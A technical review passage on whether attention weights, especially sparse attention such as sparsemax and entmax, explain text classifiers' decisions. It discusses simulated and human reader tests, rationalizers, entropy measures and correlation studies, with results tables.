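The analogy suggests that embedded methods should do best, since filters score each word separately and ignore how words interact. Treviso and Martins offered this as a possible reason for their results. They also wrote that sparse attention gives more faithful explanations "by construction". But a word with zero attention may still affect the model's output, unlike a variable with zero weight in a linear model. Meister and colleagues tested this weak point in 2021.

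The gradient explainer ranked words by the size of $\frac{\partial \hat y}{\partial x_i} \cdot x_i$, the gradient multiplied by the word's input vector. The wrapper, called erasure, found the word with the largest attention weight, blanked it out, ran the classifier again and repeated this until it had $k$ words. Because erasure used attention to choose each word, it is hardly an independent alternative to attention. On IMDB, its messages overlapped with those of top-$k$ softmax by 85% on average.

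### Results with the simulated reader

Treviso and Martins used four datasets for text classification: SST, IMDB, AG News (articles about either world affairs or business) and Yelp (reviews with one to five stars). They used a fifth, SNLI, for natural language inference. For SNLI, the explainer chose words from the first sentence only, and the reader saw the whole second sentence.

The classifiers were BiLSTMs with softmax, 1.5-entmax or sparsemax attention, and they were about equally accurate (on IMDB, for example, 91.79%, 91.72% and 91.52% respectively). The table gives each explainer's CSR in per cent. "Top-$k$" means a fixed number of words (5 for SST, 4 for SNLI and 10 for the others), and "Selective" means every word with a nonzero weight.

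| Classifier | Explainer | SST | IMDB | AG News | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Random words | 69.41 | 67.30 | 92.38 | 58.27 | 75.83 |
| Softmax | Top-$k$ gradient | 79.35 | 86.30 | 96.49 | 70.54 | 76.74 |
| Softmax | Erasure | 80.12 | 92.17 | 97.31 | 78.72 | 77.88 |
| Softmax | Top-$k$ softmax | 84.18 | 93.06 | 97.59 | 81.00 | 78.66 |
| 1.5-entmax | Top-$k$ | 85.23 | 93.32 | 97.29 | 82.20 | 80.23 |
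| 1.5-entmax | Selective | 83.96 | 92.55 | 97.30 | 81.38 | 77.25 |
| Sparsemax | Top-$k$ | 85.23 | 93.34 | 95.92 | 82.50 | 82.89 |
| Sparsemax | Selective | 85.23 | 93.24 | 95.92 | 83.55 | 82.04 |

Attention beat gradients on all five datasets, by more than ten points on Yelp and by about one on AG News. AG News was too easy to separate the methods well, since ten random words already gave a CSR of 92.38%. On SNLI, a reader who saw only the second sentence and no message matched the classifier about 74% of the time, so that is the baseline for comparing the methods on that dataset.

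Treviso and Martins warn that the CSR is comparable only between explainers of the same classifier. The SST scores of 85.23% for sparsemax and 84.18% for softmax therefore don't show that sparsemax explains better. The readers were predicting the outputs of different classifiers, and one classifier may be easier to predict. The same applies to the IMDB scores of 93.06% and 93.24%.

Comparing the selective and top-$k$ results for the same classifier is a fair test of whether it helps to select words during the computation. Selection brought a clear gain only with sparsemax on Yelp. With 1.5-entmax, it did worse than top-$k$ on four datasets and equally well on AG News. Sparse attention also does not always leave only a few words. On SST, sparsemax kept an average of 2.59 words and did as well as the top five, but it kept 12.94 on IMDB, more than the ten in the top-$k$ message, and 23.86 on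 Yelp. 1.5-entmax kept 60.61 words of the average Yelp review, which has about 130.

The gradient results also need care, because a low CSR does not show that an explanation is unfaithful. The gradient explainer ignored signs, so it ranked a word that pushed strongly towards "negative" as high as one that pushed equally strongly towards "positive". One positive review of a documentary about Chinese workers who make carnival beads mentioned their "horrible pay". The gradient message was "hurt", "horrible", "a", "excellent" and "couldn", and the reader guessed "negative". "Horrible" may well have had a large effect on the classifier, but in the opposite direction to the final label, and a message without signs can't show that direction.

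### What happens as messages grow longer

On IMDB, Treviso and Martins tried messages of 1, 3, 5, 10, 13 and 28 words, as well as the whole review. The CSR rose with message length at first, then fell. They explain the fall by pointing out that the whole review, like an empty message, contains no information about the classifier, because passing on every word involves no choice and leaves the reader to act as a second, weaker classifier.

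Treviso (2023) notes in his doctoral thesis, *Selective Sparsity for Explainability with Applications to Translation Quality Estimation*, that several readers who received only a message judged the texts at least as accurately as a bag-of-words model with the full text. On Yelp, a reader with ten words chosen by softmax attention gave the correct star rating 70.18% of the time, compared with 68.78% for the model with the whole review. The classifier that chose the words used word order and context, and its selection passed some of that information to the reader.

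In another experiment, on English-to-German translation, the reader had to predict the next German word from the German words so far and a few English source words. With no source words, it matched the translation system 21.99% of the time. One source word chosen by softmax attention raised this to 62.58%, three gave 62.82% and five gave 62.64%. Choosing one, three or five words by gradients gave 35.21%, 38.33% and 40.30%. Attention was designed to find the source word for each translated word, so its lead here is less surprising than its lead on film reviews. That design also explains why adding more words chosen by attention barely changed the result.

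A review of the old television series *Barnaby Jones* shows what the readers had to work with. The reviewer calls the series bland and its star badly miscast, but praises the "excellent theme song". Every classifier labelled the review negative. These are some of the messages and the guesses they led to:

| Explainer | Message | Reader's guess |
|---|---|---|
| Top-5 softmax | wished, excellent, remembered, miscast, figuring | positive |
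| Erasure | wished, excellent, remembered, miscast, Strangely | positive |
| Top-5 1.5-entmax | wished, remembered, Strangely, miscast, excellent | negative |
| Top-5 sparsemax | Strangely, miscast, wished, badly, excellent | negative |
| Selective sparsemax | Strangely, miscast, wished, badly, excellent, remembered, bland | negative |

Without "theme song", "excellent" looks like praise for the series. The classifier's hidden state at "excellent" could encode that the word describes a song, but the message contains only the word. Selective sparsemax represented the review most fully because it added "bland" to "badly" and "miscast". Selective 1.5-entmax sent more than twenty items, including "the", "witty" and a stray bracket from the web page's formatting.

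Erasure and top-5 1.5-entmax sent the same five words, but one reader predicted "positive" and the other "negative". Word order can't explain the difference, because the readers ignore it. The readers are programs that were trained on different messages, so they had learned different weights for the same words. A CSR therefore measures an explainer and its trained reader together. A person who saw both messages would have no reason to answer them differently.

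### Rationalizers, an alternative that hides words from the classifier

Sparse attention was not the first way to build selection into a model. Tao Lei and colleagues had introduced a rationalizer in 2016, and Jasmijn Bastings and colleagues had proposed a version that was easier to train in 2019. As Treviso describes the design, one network reads the whole text and produces a mask, which has a 1 for each word to keep and a 0 for each word to drop. A second network receives only the words that remain and predicts the label from them:

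$$z = \text{explainer}(x), \qquad \hat y = \text{predictor}(x \odot z)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that the mask multiplies the text word by word. This removes words more completely than a zero attention weight does, because the predictor never receives the dropped words, not even through the hidden states of their neighbours.

Lei and colleagues' model is harder to train because it decides at random whether to keep each word, with probabilities that it learns (a Bernoulli distribution). The "hard" version of Xu and colleagues' caption network has the same training problem. Bastings and colleagues used a distribution called HardKuma, which can return exact zeros and ones but also values in between.

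| Model | IMDB accuracy | IMDB CSR | IMDB words | Yelp accuracy | Yelp CSR | Yelp words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsemax attention | 91.52 | 93.24 | 12.94 | 75.72 | 83.55 | 23.86 |
| Bernoulli rationalizer | 86.99 | 91.66 | 39.40 | 70.12 | 84.93 | 9.15 |
| HardKuma rationalizer | 91.06 | 94.72 | 24.18 | 74.36 | 87.39 | 33.18 |

The Yelp columns show why comparing the CSR of different classifiers can mislead. The Bernoulli rationalizer had a higher CSR than sparsemax attention but was the least accurate of the three at predicting stars. Its predictor received only about nine words, so a reader given the same words had a good chance of matching its prediction. HardKuma had the highest CSR on both datasets but used more words than sparsemax.

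Treviso and Martins concluded that sparse attention was generally more accurate than the Bernoulli model and comparable to HardKuma, with much simpler training. The figures support this as a claim about convenience, but they do not show which model's messages are more faithful, because the CSR does not depend on how a model used the words in its message.

### The test with human readers

For the human test, Treviso and Martins randomly selected 200 IMDB reviews and 200 SNLI pairs. They showed each message as a cloud of shuffled words and asked the reader to predict the label of the text. For SNLI, the reader also saw the second sentence in full. Two people judged the reviews and two others judged the sentence pairs. Readers saw the messages in random order, without the name of the explainer, and could tick a box if they were unsure.

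The study also included highlights that people had marked for an earlier dataset, e-SNLI. These highlights did not cover the first sentence in pairs labelled "neither", so Treviso and Martins removed those pairs from the test. The table compares human readers with simulated readers on the same texts.

| Explainer | IMDB words | IMDB CSR, human | IMDB CSR, machine | SNLI words | SNLI CSR, human | SNLI CSR, machine |
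|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-$k$ gradient | 5 | 73.50 | 84.50 | 4 | 65.75 | 72.50 |
| Top-$k$ softmax | 5 | 89.25 | 93.00 | 4 | 72.00 | 76.50 |
| Top-$k$ 1.5-entmax | 5 | 89.25 | 92.50 | 4 | 70.00 | 81.50 |
| Selective 1.5-entmax | 27.2 | 86.50 | 92.50 | 12.9 | 75.25 | 77.00 |
| Top-$k$ sparsemax | 5 | 89.00 | 89.50 | 4 | 68.25 | 88.00 |
| Selective sparsemax | 12.8 | 87.75 | 92.50 | 8 | 72.25 | 82.00 |
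| Bernoulli rationalizer | 39.4 | 79.00 | 93.50 | 15.2 | 74.50 | 76.00 |
| HardKuma rationalizer | 24.3 | 83.75 | 93.50 | 6.4 | 79.25 | 71.50 |
| Human highlights | – | – | – | 2.8 | 83.25 | 83.50 |

Attention still beat gradients when the reader changed. On IMDB the gap was almost 16 points, too large to put down to chance in a sample of this size. The 1.5-point difference between top-$k$ softmax and selective sparsemax means very little, since it amounts to 6 judgments out of 400.

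Longer messages seem to have reduced human success more than machine success, because a person has to make sense of many unordered words, while a linear model only has to add up their weights. For the 1.5-entmax classifier, human success on IMDB fell from 89.25% with five words to 86.50% with about 27, while the machine reader's success stayed the same. With the Bernoulli messages, which averaged 39 words, human success was 79.00%, compared with 93.50% for the machine.

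On SNLI, people did better with longer messages. Selective 1.5-entmax had the highest human score for attention on this task, 75.25%, but its messages averaged 12.9 words and first sentences in SNLI have about 14, so readers saw almost the whole sentence in scrambled form. The Bernoulli messages, which are complete sentences in the published examples, gave nearly the same result, 74.50%. The improvement over four-word messages is therefore an argument for showing more of the sentence, not for sparsity.

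People had marked the human highlights to justify the true label, without reference to any classifier, so Treviso and Martins scored them against that label. The 83.25% for these highlights is therefore the readers' accuracy, and it is not an upper limit on the other methods' scores.

None of the four readers appears to have been a lay reader in the usual sense. The paper thanks seven people for "insightful group discussion" and for taking part in the human evaluation. Treviso's thesis acknowledgements list five of them, by first name, among his lab mates. The seven include Ben Peters and Vlad Niculae, two of the three inventors of entmax. The paper does not say which of the seven did the judging, but if all four readers were among them, at least two were lab mates. Hiding the explainers' names gave some protection against bias, though message length could reveal the method. Technical training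 may not matter much for guessing the sentiment of a few English words, but the results can't show how people who have never heard of a classifier would interpret such a display.

The readers agreed with each other fairly well. Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, averaged 0.70 on IMDB and 0.63 on SNLI. They were unsure about 14% of the IMDB messages and 31% of the SNLI messages. These doubts call for cautious interpretation, because on IMDB readers were unsure about 23% of the top-$k$ softmax messages but only 5% of the erasure messages, although the two sets shared most of their words. The code and trained classifiers are publicly available in the project's repository, *Sparsity, Explainability, and Communication*, but the individual human judgments are available only on request.

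### An explainer that trains together with its reader

All the explainers so far existed before the test. Treviso and Martins also trained one to do well on it. This joint explainer was a BiLSTM with sparsemax attention, separate from the softmax classifier that it had to explain. It learned at the same time as a simulated reader, and the two shared one objective to minimise:

$$-\log p(\hat y \mid m) \;+\; \lambda\,\|\tilde h - h\|^2$$

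The first term is small when the reader, given the message $m$, assigns a high probability to the classifier's label $\hat y$. The second, which they call the faithfulness term, is small when the explainer's network can reproduce $h$, the average of the classifier's hidden states. They weight the two terms equally by setting λ to 1.

Two programs that learn together can succeed by inventing a code. If the explainer always sent "the" for positive reviews and "of" for negative ones, the reader would soon learn to answer perfectly, but the messages would explain nothing. Treviso and Martins call such a code a trivial protocol and took two precautions against it. They banned 127 common English words, known as stopwords, from the messages. They also gave the explainer the classifier's label in only a fraction of cases, which reached 20% at the end of training. In the other cases, the explainer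 had to choose words without it.

The study's best result was on IMDB, where human readers named the classifier's label 96.75% of the time from messages averaging 2.7 words. The message was "great excellent" for the bead documentary and "bland badly something" for *Barnaby Jones*, which leaves out the misleading praise for the theme song.

On SNLI, the simulated reader matched the classifier 93.50% of the time, again the best result in the study, but people matched it only 58.00% of the time, the worst. They were unsure about 65% of the messages. The simulated reader evidently got information from the words that people did not. In one example, the first sentence described a woman eating dinner in a black coat, and the second described a woman in a blue coat. The joint explainer sent "woman black", which makes sense to a person. For a sentence about people swimming in a pool, it sent "pool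 swim staircase", and even the simulated reader wrongly predicted that the two sentences contradicted each other.

Both averages in the faithfulness term, $h$ and $\tilde h$, cover every position in the text, including the words that the explainer leaves out of the message. The term therefore encourages the explainer's network to represent the whole text much as the classifier does, but despite its name, it does not check that the words in the message are the ones that mattered to the classifier.

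### Codes that succeed without explaining

To look for trivial protocols, Treviso and Martins counted how often each word appeared in the messages and computed the entropy of these frequencies:

$$H = -\sum_w f_w \log f_w$$

Here $f_w$ is the share of message words that are $w$. Entropy would be very low if an explainer always sent one of two words, and high if it drew evenly on a large vocabulary. The researchers then varied β, the probability, at the end of training, that the joint explainer received the classifier's label. These results are for a separate set of texts that they used to choose settings.

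| β | IMDB entropy | IMDB CSR | SNLI entropy | SNLI CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.16 | 93.04 | 9.81 | 80.74 |
| 0.2 | 6.05 | 98.52 | 9.81 | 93.44 |
| 0.5 | 5.63 | 99.68 | 9.45 | 95.81 |
| 1 | 3.72 | 99.92 | 9.01 | 97.49 |

When the explainer always had the label on IMDB, communication was almost perfect and the entropy fell to 3.72, compared with 9.13 to 11.38 for the other explainers. If the unit is bits, as the size of the numbers suggests, 3.72 corresponds to about 13 equally common words, while the 9.38 of top-$k$ softmax corresponds to about 670. Thirteen words are enough to signal the label but too few to describe what was distinctive about thousands of different reviews. Treviso and Martins accepted that the CSR does not capture the quality of an explanation, and chose β = 0.2 as a compromise.

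On SNLI, however, only the human test revealed the problem; entropy did not. As β rose from 0 to 0.2, the CSR increased by almost 13 points, while the entropy did not change and stayed in the same range as for the other explainers. Yet the messages from this version were the ones that people could not understand. Entropy can miss a code because a code does not need a small vocabulary. An explainer could, for instance, send mostly nouns for one label and mostly verbs for another, and still use thousands of different words.

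The weakness affects every explainer, not only the joint one, because the CSR formula gives each of them the classifier's label. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) made this criticism in *Evaluating Explanations*. They described an explainer that would get a perfect score by marking the first tenth of the words in a text when the label is positive and the next tenth when it is negative. They thought limits on the explainer and the reader would probably solve only part of the problem. They preferred to show explanations while the reader is learning and withhold them during the test, so that the reader cannot get the answer from the explanation. Treviso agreed in his thesis that this removes the effect of trivial protocols, and adopted the design for a later explainer that teaches a student model.

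Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found the same danger in a wider group of methods. When one network learns to select parts of an input while another learns to predict from the selection, the selection can encode the prediction. This is also a concern for rationalizers, because the second network receives only the chosen words, but the first processes the full text and can encode its own prediction in the words it selects.

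An explanation can reveal the answer and still be good, since it is hard to justify an answer without hinting at it. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, estimated that explanations written by people revealed the label about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another. They recommended measuring how much an explanation adds to what a reader could guess from the input alone, separately for explanations that reveal the label by themselves and those that don't. The CSR can't make this separation on IMDB because the reader sees only the message, so every success is a case in which the message alone revealed the label.

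### Did the readers predict the classifier or judge the review?

Even without a code, readers could get a high CSR simply by working out the document's true label. Their task was to predict the label, which didn't require them to think about the classifier. The softmax classifier was right about 91.79% of IMDB reviews, so someone who always knew the true label and ignored the classifier would have had a CSR of 91.79%. That is higher than the 89.25% that people reached with softmax attention.

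Treviso and Martins also reported how often the human readers named the true label. On SNLI, readers given top-$k$ softmax messages matched the true label 82.75% of the time and the classifier's prediction 72.00% of the time. With every machine explainer, they matched the true label more often than the prediction, by 8 to 13 points. This shows that they were solving the language task themselves, so their answers differed from the classifier's when it made mistakes.

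On IMDB the two figures are closer: 89.25% for the classifier's label and 88.25% for the true one. They can differ only on reviews that the classifier got wrong. At its usual error rate, it would get about 16 of the 200 reviews wrong, which accounts for 32 of the two readers' 400 judgments. The one-point difference is 4 judgments, so the readers must have chosen the classifier's label 18 times and the true label 14 times, which is barely better than chance. With gradient messages the split was 17 to 15, and with erasure it was 22 to 10.

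The same arithmetic gives 31 to 1 for the joint explainer, where the two figures were 96.75% and 89.25%. Its messages conveyed the classifier's answer to people, including when that answer was wrong, but they do not show why the classifier gave it. Suppose the classifier wrongly labels a positive review as negative because of a low number in it, and the review also contains the word "boring". An explainer trained to convey the label could send "boring", and the reader would correctly guess "negative", even though "boring" might have played no part in the mistake. To find out, someone would have to remove the word and run the classifier again, which Treviso and Martins did not do. They describe successful communication as a criterion of how plausible an explanation is, and it is a reasonable measure of plausibility.

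Hase and Bansal had avoided this problem by balancing their examples, and Pruthi and colleagues did the same in a small test that included attention. They gave 30 crowdworkers 60 film reviews each. The workers saw the classifier's label and some highlighted words for 40 of the reviews, then predicted its label for the other 20 without highlights. The classifier had mislabelled half of the reviews, so a worker who judged every review's sentiment correctly would have scored only about 50%.

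The workers averaged 69.0% after seeing highlights from attention, 68.0% after highlights from LIME and 75.0% after random highlights. None of the differences was statistically significant, but with ten people in each group, the test could have missed a modest benefit. The test was also harder than the word-cloud test, because the workers had to form a general idea of the classifier from 40 examples. Pruthi and colleagues suspected that people find this difficult with a few fixed examples, and suggested letting them try inputs of their own.

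## The 2021 test of whether sparse attention points to fewer input words

The tests with word clouds and crowdworkers measured how well readers could predict a classifier's decisions. They did not show whether the words that sparse attention leaves out had no influence on those decisions. Meister and colleagues studied that question in 2021. They found no sign that sparse attention identifies a short list of influential words, and they suspected that it makes attention even less suitable as an explanation. The evidence for the finding is fairly good, but the suspicion has much weaker support, partly because one of their tables contradicts their interpretation of it.

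### Why a weight at "good" can be about "not"

Consider a classifier that labels the text "not a good film" negative. Let each hidden state again be a single number, and let a negative average lead to the label "negative". In a BiLSTM, the hidden state at "good" can depend on every word in the text. Suppose it is

$$h_{\text{good}} = 2\,x_{\text{good}} - 4\,x_{\text{not}}$$

where each $x$ is 1 if the word is in the text and 0 if it isn't. Both words are there, so the hidden state is −2. Suppose also that sparsemax gives this position a weight of 1 and the other three positions a weight of 0. The average is then −2, the label is "negative", and the attention map shades only "good".

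The map correctly shows that the hidden states at "not", "a" and "film" contributed nothing to the average, but it is wrong about which words mattered. If someone deletes "not", the hidden state at "good" becomes 2 and the label changes to "positive", even though "not" had a weight of zero. A reader who saw only "good" would guess "positive", and one who also saw the original label might conclude that the classifier treats "good" as a criticism.

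Softmax would give "not" some shading, but that shading would also describe a hidden state rather than a word, so softmax has the same problem. Sparse attention also leaves some words blank, which makes them look as if the classifier ignored them.

The same point holds for any network of this kind. If the weights stay fixed, a small change in word $i$ changes the average by

$$\frac{\partial c}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j p_j\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}$$

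A weight of zero at position $i$ removes one term from this sum, the effect of the word there on its own hidden state. The word still affects the average through every other hidden state that depends on it and has a nonzero weight. It can also change the scores, and so the weights. A short list of nonzero weights is therefore a short list of influential words only if each hidden state depends mainly on the word at its own position.

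### How many words shape one hidden state

Meister and colleagues tested this condition on three of the datasets from the 2019 dispute: IMDB, SST and the hockey and baseball posts. They used a BiLSTM and a small transformer with two layers and one attention head. The models were between 79% and 91% accurate.

For each hidden state $h_j$, they calculated how strongly its length responds to a small change in each input word, and divided by the total so that the words' shares sum to 1. They then computed the entropy of these shares and divided it by the largest value possible for a text of $n$ words:

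$$g_j(x_i) = \frac{\big\|\,\partial \|h_j\| / \partial x_i\,\big\|}{\sum_k \big\|\,\partial \|h_j\| / \partial x_k\,\big\|}, \qquad \tilde H_j = -\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_i g_j(x_i)\,\log g_j(x_i)$$

The result is 0 if a single word has all the influence on the hidden state and 1 if every word has the same influence. In the example above, "not" has two thirds of the influence on the hidden state at "good", and "good" has one third, which gives 0.46. These are the averages for the real models:

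| Model | IMDB | Hockey or baseball | SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, softmax | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| BiLSTM, sparsemax | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Transformer, softmax | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Transformer, sparsemax | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.63 |

In an IMDB review of average length (179 words), an entropy of 0.71 corresponds to about 40 equally influential words. Even the lowest entropy in the table, 0.46, corresponds to about nine such words in a typical hockey or baseball post. An attention map that shades one word for each hidden state leaves out most of this influence.

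The entropy does not show which words are influential. If "good" had two thirds of the influence and "not" one third, the entropy would still be 0.46. A low value therefore would not prove a close match between hidden states and words, although a high value does rule one out.

Meister and colleagues also suggested that sparse attention may encourage more mixing. The results in this table don't support that idea, because sparsemax had the lower entropy in five of the six comparisons. Most of the differences are smaller than the variation between texts, so sparsemax seems to have made little difference.

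In a further experiment, Meister and colleagues showed that networks can move information between positions. They took a trained model, kept its parameters and changed its attention weights as much as they could. Like Wiegreffe and Pinter, they also trained new models from scratch with the same aim. On IMDB, both versions of the BiLSTM reached a divergence of 0.67 from the original weights, close to the maximum. Accuracy fell to 76% in the model with the old parameters but stayed at 90% in the new one. If both models need the same information to be equally accurate, the new one must have learned to store it at other positions.

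### A setting for sparsity and a contradictory sign

Although the hidden states mix information from many words, the output may depend on only a few, since many of the influences could be too small to affect it. Meister and colleagues therefore used gradients and deletion to measure each word's share of the total importance to the output, and computed the entropy of those shares too. If sparse attention made a model rely on fewer words, this entropy should fall as attention became sparser.

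To vary the sparsity, they used sparsegen, a function that Laha, Chemmengath and colleagues (2018), in *On Controllable Sparse Alternatives to Softmax*, had introduced. It adds one term to sparsemax:

$$\text{sparsegen}(z) = \underset{p}{\text{argmin}}\ \|p - z\|^2 - \lambda\,\|p\|^2 = \text{sparsemax}\!\left(\frac{z}{1-\lambda}\right), \qquad \lambda < 1$$

The sum of squared weights, $\|p\|^2$, is largest when one word has all the weight, so a positive λ favours concentrated weights and a negative λ favours even ones. At λ = 0 the function is sparsemax. For the review "Superb acting, slow start", with the same scores as before, the weights are:

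| λ | superb | acting | slow | start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −9 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| −3 | 0.525 | 0.4 | 0.075 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Meister and colleagues found that the entropy of word importance was high in all their models, whatever the function. They then measured its correlation with λ. For the BiLSTM, the correlation was −0.935 on IMDB, −0.675 on the hockey and baseball posts and −0.866 on SST. For the transformer, the correlations were −0.830, −0.409 and −0.810, in the same order.

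Their paper defines λ so that a larger value means sparser attention. A negative correlation then means that entropy fell as attention became sparser, so importance became concentrated on fewer words. But the paper states the opposite, that "entropy of feature importance increases as we raise the degree of sparsity".

The definition is sound. Laha and colleagues reverse the limits in one sentence, where they write that the weights become even as λ approaches 1. Their formula contradicts that sentence, and so do their translation experiments, in which a larger λ produced sparser attention maps. Either Meister and colleagues misread their own table, or the signs in it are wrong, perhaps because the calculation used a parameter that ran in the opposite direction to λ. If the table is right, it is evidence in favour of sparse attention.

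Even with the right sign, the correlation would show only how steady the trend was, not how large it was. A correlation of −0.935 could describe a fall in entropy from 0.95 to 0.94. λ is also not a direct measure of sparsity, because a network can learn smaller scores and undo the division by 1 − λ. A peer reviewer for the conference NeurIPS had argued that Laha and colleagues' function and sparsemax should in theory perform exactly the same. The paper therefore supports the finding that importance stayed spread over many words, but it does not establish whether sparsity increased or reduced that spread.

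### Attention follows hidden states more closely than words

Meister and colleagues also repeated Jain and Wallace's comparison of attention with other measures of importance, for both words and hidden states. The table gives the average correlation (Kendall's τ) between attention weights and importance as measured by gradients.

| Model | IMDB, hidden states | IMDB, words | Hockey or baseball, hidden states | Hockey or baseball, words | SST, hidden states | SST, words |
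|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, softmax | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| BiLSTM, sparsemax | 0.98 | 0.31 | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.45 |
| Transformer, softmax | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Transformer, sparsemax | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.88 | 0.67 |

With the BiLSTM, sparsemax made attention agree almost perfectly with the importance of hidden states. Much of this agreement follows from the arithmetic, because a hidden state with a weight of zero adds nothing to the average. A small change in that state usually leaves its weight at zero, so its gradient is zero too. The two rankings then agree about every hidden state that sparsemax drops.

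The results for words are less consistent. The transformer's correlation on IMDB fell from 0.67 to 0.44, the largest drop in the table, but the BiLSTM's correlation on SST rose from 0.25 to 0.45. By the deletion measure, however, the transformer's correlation on IMDB barely changed, from 0.20 to 0.21. Sparsemax lowered the correlation with word importance in seven of the twelve combinations of measure, model and dataset, and raised it in five.

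Meister and colleagues also reported that on IMDB this correlation declined as λ increased, and took it as a sign that sparse attention may be less faithful. But their version of Kendall's τ, called τ-b, penalises sparse weights even when they pick exactly the right words. It is

$$\tau_b = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\sqrt{(\text{pairs with different weights}) \times (\text{pairs with different importance})}}$$

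Suppose the true order of importance in the short review is "superb", "acting", "slow", "start", and sparsemax gives them weights of 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0. The weights put five of the six pairs in the true order and tie the sixth, so τ-b is $5/\sqrt{5 \times 6}$, or 0.91, even though no pair is in the wrong order. The highest possible τ-b is much lower in longer texts. If a 179-word review has 13 nonzero weights, about as many as Treviso and Martins' sparsemax classifier kept on IMDB, and no two words are equally important, τ-b cannot exceed about 0.37.

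The BiLSTM's 0.31 on IMDB might therefore be close to the best possible score. This limit does not apply to hidden states, because there the same positions tie in both rankings. For words, the limit should tend to lower the correlation as weights become sparser, whether or not the remaining words are the right ones, so the decline is weak evidence against sparse attention.

The choice of measure also matters for softmax. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* uses the Pearson correlation, which compares the sizes of the values rather than their order, so it is less affected by noise among unimportant words. For an ordinary LSTM on IMDB, the Pearson correlation between attention and gradients was 0.80, while Jain and Wallace found a τ of 0.37 for a similar model.

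### Tests in which the relevant part is known

Gradients and deletion are imperfect ways to tell which parts of the input a model used. Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022), in *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, avoided this problem with a task in which only one part of the input determines the answer. Each input was a mosaic of nine small photographs. One showed a car, a plane or a bird, and the other eight came from seven other categories, such as dogs or ships. The model had to identify which of the three was present, but its training data did not include the position of the relevant photograph.

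One network scored each photograph separately. The model turned the scores into weights, used them to average the photographs, and passed the average to a second network, which chose the label. Pandey and colleagues counted the focus as correct if the relevant photograph had the highest score. They tested models that averaged the raw photographs and models that averaged features from the sixth layer of the scoring network.

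| Function | Raw: accuracy (%) | Raw: correct focus (%) | Raw: photographs with weight above 0.01 | Features: accuracy (%) | Features: correct focus (%) | Features: photographs with weight above 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 95.04 | 79.77 | 4.23 | 95.12 | 86.21 | 4.74 |
| Softmax with a penalty on entropy | 94.76 | 79.97 | 3.49 | 95.39 | 83.64 | 3.61 |
| Sparsemax | 95.80 | 91.43 | 1.91 | 94.23 | 85.54 | 2.46 |
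| Spherical softmax | 95.17 | 91.07 | 2.61 | 95.07 | 91.34 | 4.75 |

With raw photographs, sparsemax raised correct focus by almost 12 percentage points and hardly changed accuracy. This is the clearest result in favour of sparse attention among these studies. But the gain disappeared when the model averaged features, which is closer to how attention works in practice. There was also no gain on an artificial dataset of points in a plane, where correct focus was 77.80% with softmax and 77.08% with sparsemax.

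Sparsity alone does not seem to have produced the gain. The entropy penalty made the weights sparser without improving the focus of the raw-photograph model. Spherical softmax, which squares each score and divides by the sum of the squares, had the best focus with features even though it spread its weights more widely than any other function in the table.

The mosaics also avoid the difficulty in "not a good film", because the first network processes each photograph separately. The features at one position contain nothing about the other photographs, so a photograph with a weight of zero is left out of the average. The favourable result therefore comes from a setting where the inputs aren't mixed, and it doesn't carry over to a BiLSTM or a transformer, which do mix them.

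Even without mixing, a model can be accurate and focus on the wrong part. Pandey and colleagues built artificial examples in which a model was perfectly accurate but focused on the correct part in only about 70% of cases. In one, the first network scored two of the three relevant classes highly but treated the third as background. When the third class was present, the model put its weight on irrelevant parts, and the second network learned to predict the third class from an average of background parts. If the third class were "bird", the map for a mosaic of photographs might highlight a dog instead.

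Other models failed for different reasons. If the first network is too simple to separate relevant parts from background, the second can learn to compensate for its mistakes. If the second network is powerful enough to predict the label from an even average of all nine parts, training may reach perfect accuracy before the first network has learned where to focus.

Pandey and colleagues also tested ordinary photographs, using Xu and colleagues' caption network and a dataset that gives a bounding box for each object. When the network produced a word such as "dog", they compared the attention map with the dog's box. The cosine similarity, which would be 1 for a perfect match, averaged 0.54. It fell to 0.43 when they kept only the 20 cells with the largest weights, out of 196, and was 0.24 for 20 random cells. A small selection inside a large box also gets a low score, so the drop to 0.43 doesn't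 show that the 20 cells were in the wrong place.

### Remedies that tie hidden states to their words

If mixing is the problem, one solution is to train the encoder to keep each hidden state close to its own word. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, tried this with BiLSTM classifiers on the datasets from the 2019 dispute. They pointed out that ordinary classification training doesn't require the hidden state at "good" to preserve the word "good", so the network can discard any information it doesn't need to predict the label.

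They compared four changes. Concatenation places the word's input vector $e_t$ next to its hidden state, and a residual connection adds the two together. Tying leaves the network as it is but adds a penalty for the distance between them:

$$\frac{\delta}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \|h_t - e_t\|^2$$

Here $T$ is the number of words and δ sets the strength of the penalty. The last change adds a training task in which the network predicts hidden words from the rest of the text.

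Tutek and Šnajder tested the results by shuffling the attention weights of the trained models. If the hidden states differ in what they contribute, shuffling should lower performance. The table gives F1 as a percentage, followed by the points lost after shuffling.

| Change to the model | SST: F1 | SST: loss | IMDB: F1 | IMDB: loss | Hockey or baseball: F1 | Hockey or baseball: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
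| None | 84.2 | 5.0 | 88.3 | 13.4 | 90.9 | 14.1 |
| Concatenation | 83.7 | 4.7 | 88.3 | 14.0 | 91.3 | 28.2 |
| Tying | 83.5 | 18.0 | 87.1 | 43.3 | 91.4 | 43.2 |
| Predicting hidden words | 82.8 | 15.6 | 87.5 | 26.5 | 91.5 | 66.0 |

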